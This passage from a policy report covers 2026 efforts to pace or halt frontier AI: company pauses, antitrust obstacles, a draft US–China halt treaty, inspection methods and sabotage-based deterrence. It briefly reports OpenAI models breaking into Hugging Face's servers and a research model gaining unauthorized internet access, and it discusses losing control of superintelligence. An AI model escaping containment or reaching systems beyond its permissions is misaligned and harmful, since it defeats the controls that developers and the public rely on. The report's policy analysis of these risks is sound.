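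The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total passed 1,300 within a week. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

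### Doubts about the companies' motives

Some critics think these appeals are marketing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before the June article. A company preparing to sell shares benefits when people believe its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Other critics suspect the leading companies of protecting their position, because a slowdown that binds everyone could keep them ahead. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing that same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would face both accusations.

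Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when it was accused of hype and regulatory capture. The law he proposed in November would bind his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and opposes any federal law that would stop states from going further. Costly rules could still favour a company with Anthropic's money. But marketing is a poor explanation for the July statement, because employees of competing firms supported it together and 267 people had signed it anonymously by the end of the first day.

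The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer because it concerns what companies do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents, but this does not explain why it would oppose audits.

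Other critics accept that the companies are sincere but object to their strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned in September, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

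### Pauses taken alone

OpenAI has paused some of its work more than once. After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Outside experts told Nolan that the models might have reached the danger level OpenAI calls "critical", at which it had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap.

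OpenAI paused a wider range of work on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In each case OpenAI paused while it repaired its own controls, and its competitors carried on. Google's release of 18 November was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier.

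Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, putting off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also a short time for research on alignment, which Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company has no plan to solve for superintelligence.

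The same announcement shows how much less a company will do alone than it recommends for everyone. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, which suggests that investors do not punish a short delay, although rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating.

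The White House convened six AI companies on 29 September to sign a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the accord encouraged speed rather than restraint. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

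### What rivals share

Companies have found it easier to share safety work than to slow down. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, agreed to tell each other about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, attacks on their systems, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement does not cover training plans or release dates, which rivals would need to know to coordinate their pace.

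That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, but neither showed the other what it was building next. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

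More recent cooperation between AI companies has mostly come after something went wrong. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published its findings in August 2026, so OpenAI's competitors could learn from the failure. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the same thing had happened to them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement and withheld the methods.

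Secrecy limits how much AI companies share with each other. Training methods are among a company's most valuable trade secrets, and Anthropic removes details of them from its public risk reports. Since July, it has guaranteed only about 200 employees access to the complete reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance. A company that guards information this closely from its own staff will not readily give it to a competitor. Sharing also creates security risks, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard is useful to attackers. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, evenly placed rivals continue to show restraint only when each can see the other's progress.

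### Would an agreement be legal?

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, five sponsors of state AI safety laws asked the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and let third parties verify it. Amodei's plan, published later that month, also includes joint limits on the rate of progress, but he warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

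American law gives AI companies good grounds for caution about agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products is close to a textbook example. A good motive is not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. European law also covers agreements to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The carmakers had held back a technology that would have benefited the public,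 whereas AI companies would be trying to prevent harm. European law exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but no court has decided whether a safety pause would qualify.

Antitrust law allows each company to slow down on its own. Competitors may also generally share information about threats and write technical safety standards together, as long as they do not use the meetings to fix prices or output. American courts protect joint lobbying for regulation, even when the regulation would reduce competition. "Pacing the Frontier" was a request of this kind. A direct agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models would be much riskier legally.

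Antitrust law is hardest to apply to agreements that fall between a safety standard and a slowdown. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work until they had adequate precautions. In a survey cited in the paper, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A court might look more favorably on a pause that began with a failed test and ended once the problem was fixed than on a general limit on the speed of development, but the paper still identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle.

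Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by passing an exemption, or the president could do so through the Defense Production Act. The act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved as necessary for national defence. The Trump administration used that power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The administration is unlikely to use it for a pause that its Treasury secretary has called impossible. The state legislators' appeal does not protect companies either, because a state can shield competitors from federal antitrust law only by adopting a clear policy and supervising it.

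As an easier first step, companies can send a draft agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable reply would not stop private parties from suing for damages, but it would lower the legal risk considerably. A refusal would show that the law is a real obstacle.

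## Could an agreement to slow or halt AI be written and checked?

Researchers have written a detailed draft of an agreement to halt frontier AI development. Checking compliance would be harder. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run with existing methods, but they would struggle to find a small group of researchers or AI systems working out how to do more with fewer chips.

### From hotlines to a halt

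The least demanding proposals would have the United States and China share information and test models together. Ten days before the New York talks, a Washington think tank, the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the two governments to aim for five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
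- a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions
- a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The think tank argued that this requires self-interest rather than trust, because a rogue American model that caused chaos in China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It also thought the United States might gain from publishing its safety research even if China published none, since Chinese developers could build the methods into models that anyone can download. The governments have since announced an incident channel, which resembles the first item.

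A more ambitious agreement would impose limits once an agreed danger sign appeared. The second item on the list, a shared definition of threats, could grow into such an agreement because it would describe the threats that require both countries to slow down. The item's wording came from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted talks to separate real threats from mere technological competition. Such an agreement is easier to sign because it restricts neither country until the sign appears. But the two governments might disagree about whether it had appeared, and by then the dangerous model could already exist.

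The most demanding proposals call for a full halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and they think a halt might have to last for decades. They prefer to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and because controlling how people use a dangerous model is harder than preventing its training. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged that the two countries were not ready even to slow down.

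### What the draft would require

Each member country would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows which training run would produce such a system, members would also give up activities that bring it materially closer.

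The limits on training runs are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run. Chip quantities are measured in units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
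| Smaller training runs | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues describe all their numbers as best guesses.

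Members would have 120 days to move every larger cluster to a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. Separate rules would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

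An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run inspections and could change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Both governments would also keep using their own spies and satellites.

A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, gives the inspected country no right to refuse. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would still have no proof of a violation.

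Countries that stayed out would face an embargo on AI chips and chip-making equipment, and possibly sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. A member could leave with a year's notice but would first have to surrender or disable its larger clusters and its chip-making equipment. The proposal is for worldwide coverage because, by its estimates, an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

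Most of these terms have precedents in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. It also carries out inspections in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These precedents show that such terms are feasible, but they don't guarantee success. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

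### How inspectors would check

Verification matters to companies as well as governments, since Anthropic has said it would expect to pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available methods on the assumption that a rich and determined state would try to defeat them.

Inspectors would start by locating the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centers, and most of them contain no such chips. The millions of chips already sold are harder to trace because nobody has kept a central register of them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

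At each declared data center, inspectors would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. They could also watch the exits. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors weigh vehicles leaving former missile plants and X-ray some of them.

It is harder to confirm what the chips are doing, because training a model and running a finished one both consist of basic arithmetic. The operator would have to account for enough chip time to show that too little remained for a forbidden training run. One promising method is for inspectors to divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. This would hinder large training runs, which need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but a finished model could still answer questions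 because it needs far fewer chips. Inspectors would not need to see any code. The slow connections might also prevent some legitimate work with images and video, and new ways to train across slow connections could defeat the method.

A more revealing check would repeat small parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Neither country would want the other to see its code, so the check would require a data center that both trust not to leak secrets. Alternatively, engineers could seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it.

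Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal activity that monitoring equipment misses. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff, and the draft agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

| Method | Time to prepare, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips, satellite images, slow connections between groups | Under 1 year |
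| Joint monitoring of data center entrances | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | 2 to 4 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | 1 to 5 years |
| Sealed monitoring processors that check how chips are used | 2 to 5 years |

These dates have probably slipped. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring built into chips and still expected it to take two to five years. An agreement signed now would therefore depend on letting foreign inspectors into data centers. China may find slow connections the easiest check to accept, because they don't expose the model weights and training methods that Chatham House thinks the country cannot reveal.

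### If a country cheated

AI chips look much like other computers from a distance, and a country can put them in an ordinary building, so sceptics object that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. But the chips are harder to hide in large numbers.

A country could declare all its large data centers and welcome inspectors, but train a model on undeclared chips elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit and when authorities should have found them. They also assess which checks would help foreign inspectors.

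| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the limit | Target date for finding them | Most useful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, smuggling investigations, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |

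Inspectors at the declared sites would miss the violation, since every chip there would be present and doing permitted work. Satellites might detect a cluster of 1,000 chips, but not reliably, and power monitoring would not help at that size. Sales records would reveal the cluster if the country had bought its chips openly. If it had smuggled them or made them in a secret factory, the best hope of finding the cluster would be a whistleblower or intelligence on smuggling. An inspection could then confirm the tip, unless the country was China or the United States and vetoed it.

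The target dates also leave little margin, because a country that began training on the first day could finish at about the time inspectors were due to find the cluster. But a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would probably be well behind today's best. A run a hundred times larger would take more than three years on 1,000 chips. Even on 10,000 chips it would take about four months, in a building visible to satellites. The missile silo objection is therefore weaker for the largest training runs, as long as developers don't learn to train equally capable models with much less computing.

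### Why research is harder to police

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that had needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Sixteen H100s could train it in three days, and the run would not need an inspector's approval. Any fixed limit on computing would soon fail to prevent the training of such models, which is why the draft restricts research too.

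Those restrictions are much harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers could have found about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s, which is half the number of chips the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. So a secret research group could do valuable work without breaking the chip rules, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

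Secret researchers would still face obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so testing them properly takes more chips. Only perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI research, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

Of the 28 methods he lists, he considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most useful against secret projects, and both are available now. Rewards might encourage whistleblowers. The American financial regulator pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, software could search code for forbidden research and report only violations, though somebody would first have to make it hard to fool. Inspectors could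 also check training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. These inspections wouldn't find a secret research group, but they could stop it from using its discoveries on the largest computers.

Automated research would weaken many of these checks. Investigators can interview human researchers, and a researcher may decide to report a prohibited project, but a state could run many copies of an AI researcher with only a few people knowing about it. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. The 2025 draft mainly controls training, and it warns that once models can automate much of AI development, an agreement would also need more invasive controls on running them. Its judgement that the agreement would be technically sufficient if implemented at once looks less secure now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

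### Power, force and the nuclear example

An agency that can read researchers' code and shut down data centers could abuse that power. Scher himself warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression. But Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because it might give fewer than ten people control of an obedient superintelligence, and with it unrivalled power. This argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting the certain harm of surveillance to guard against a distant danger.

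Enforcement could also start a war. Under the draft, members may use force only as a last resort, and they must explain each attack publicly and stop once the threat has gone. Members may not retaliate, but that rule would not bind a country that never joined. The paper cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, so the threat of bombing is least believable against the two countries whose compliance matters most.

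The history of nuclear arms control suggests that an AI agreement could be slow to reach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first atomic bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear arsenals only in 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks. Partial agreements can come sooner. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with hotlines and exchanges of information, then adding limits and finally the halt.

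China may also prefer to catch up before it negotiates. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says the better parallel for AI is China's nuclear policy, in which it appears to be racing for parity rather than accepting limits from a weaker position. Beijing may also see proposed AI deals as a covert attempt to contain it. A staged agreement would give both sides time to build trust, but AI companies would keep improving their models in the early stages.

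### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or lose control of it. A threatened state could spy on the project, secretly tamper with its training, launch cyberattacks on its data centers and finally bomb them. If each side expected this response, neither would make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such deterrence already exists and proposes stabilising it by making the steps of escalation clear and building data centers far from cities.

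Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under the AI version a state would have to strike first, at a project it might not be able to see and before it crossed a line that nobody has defined. Peter Wildeford raised such objections in 2025, and analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, questioned whether sabotage would reliably stop a rival's project. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement, argued that states would have to act well before superintelligence was close, because once it was close AI might improve too fast for them to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence can work without precise red lines.

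Deterrence also requires much of the same information as a treaty. A state can't sabotage a cluster it hasn't found, and without inspectors it would have to find clusters through spies, satellites and defectors.
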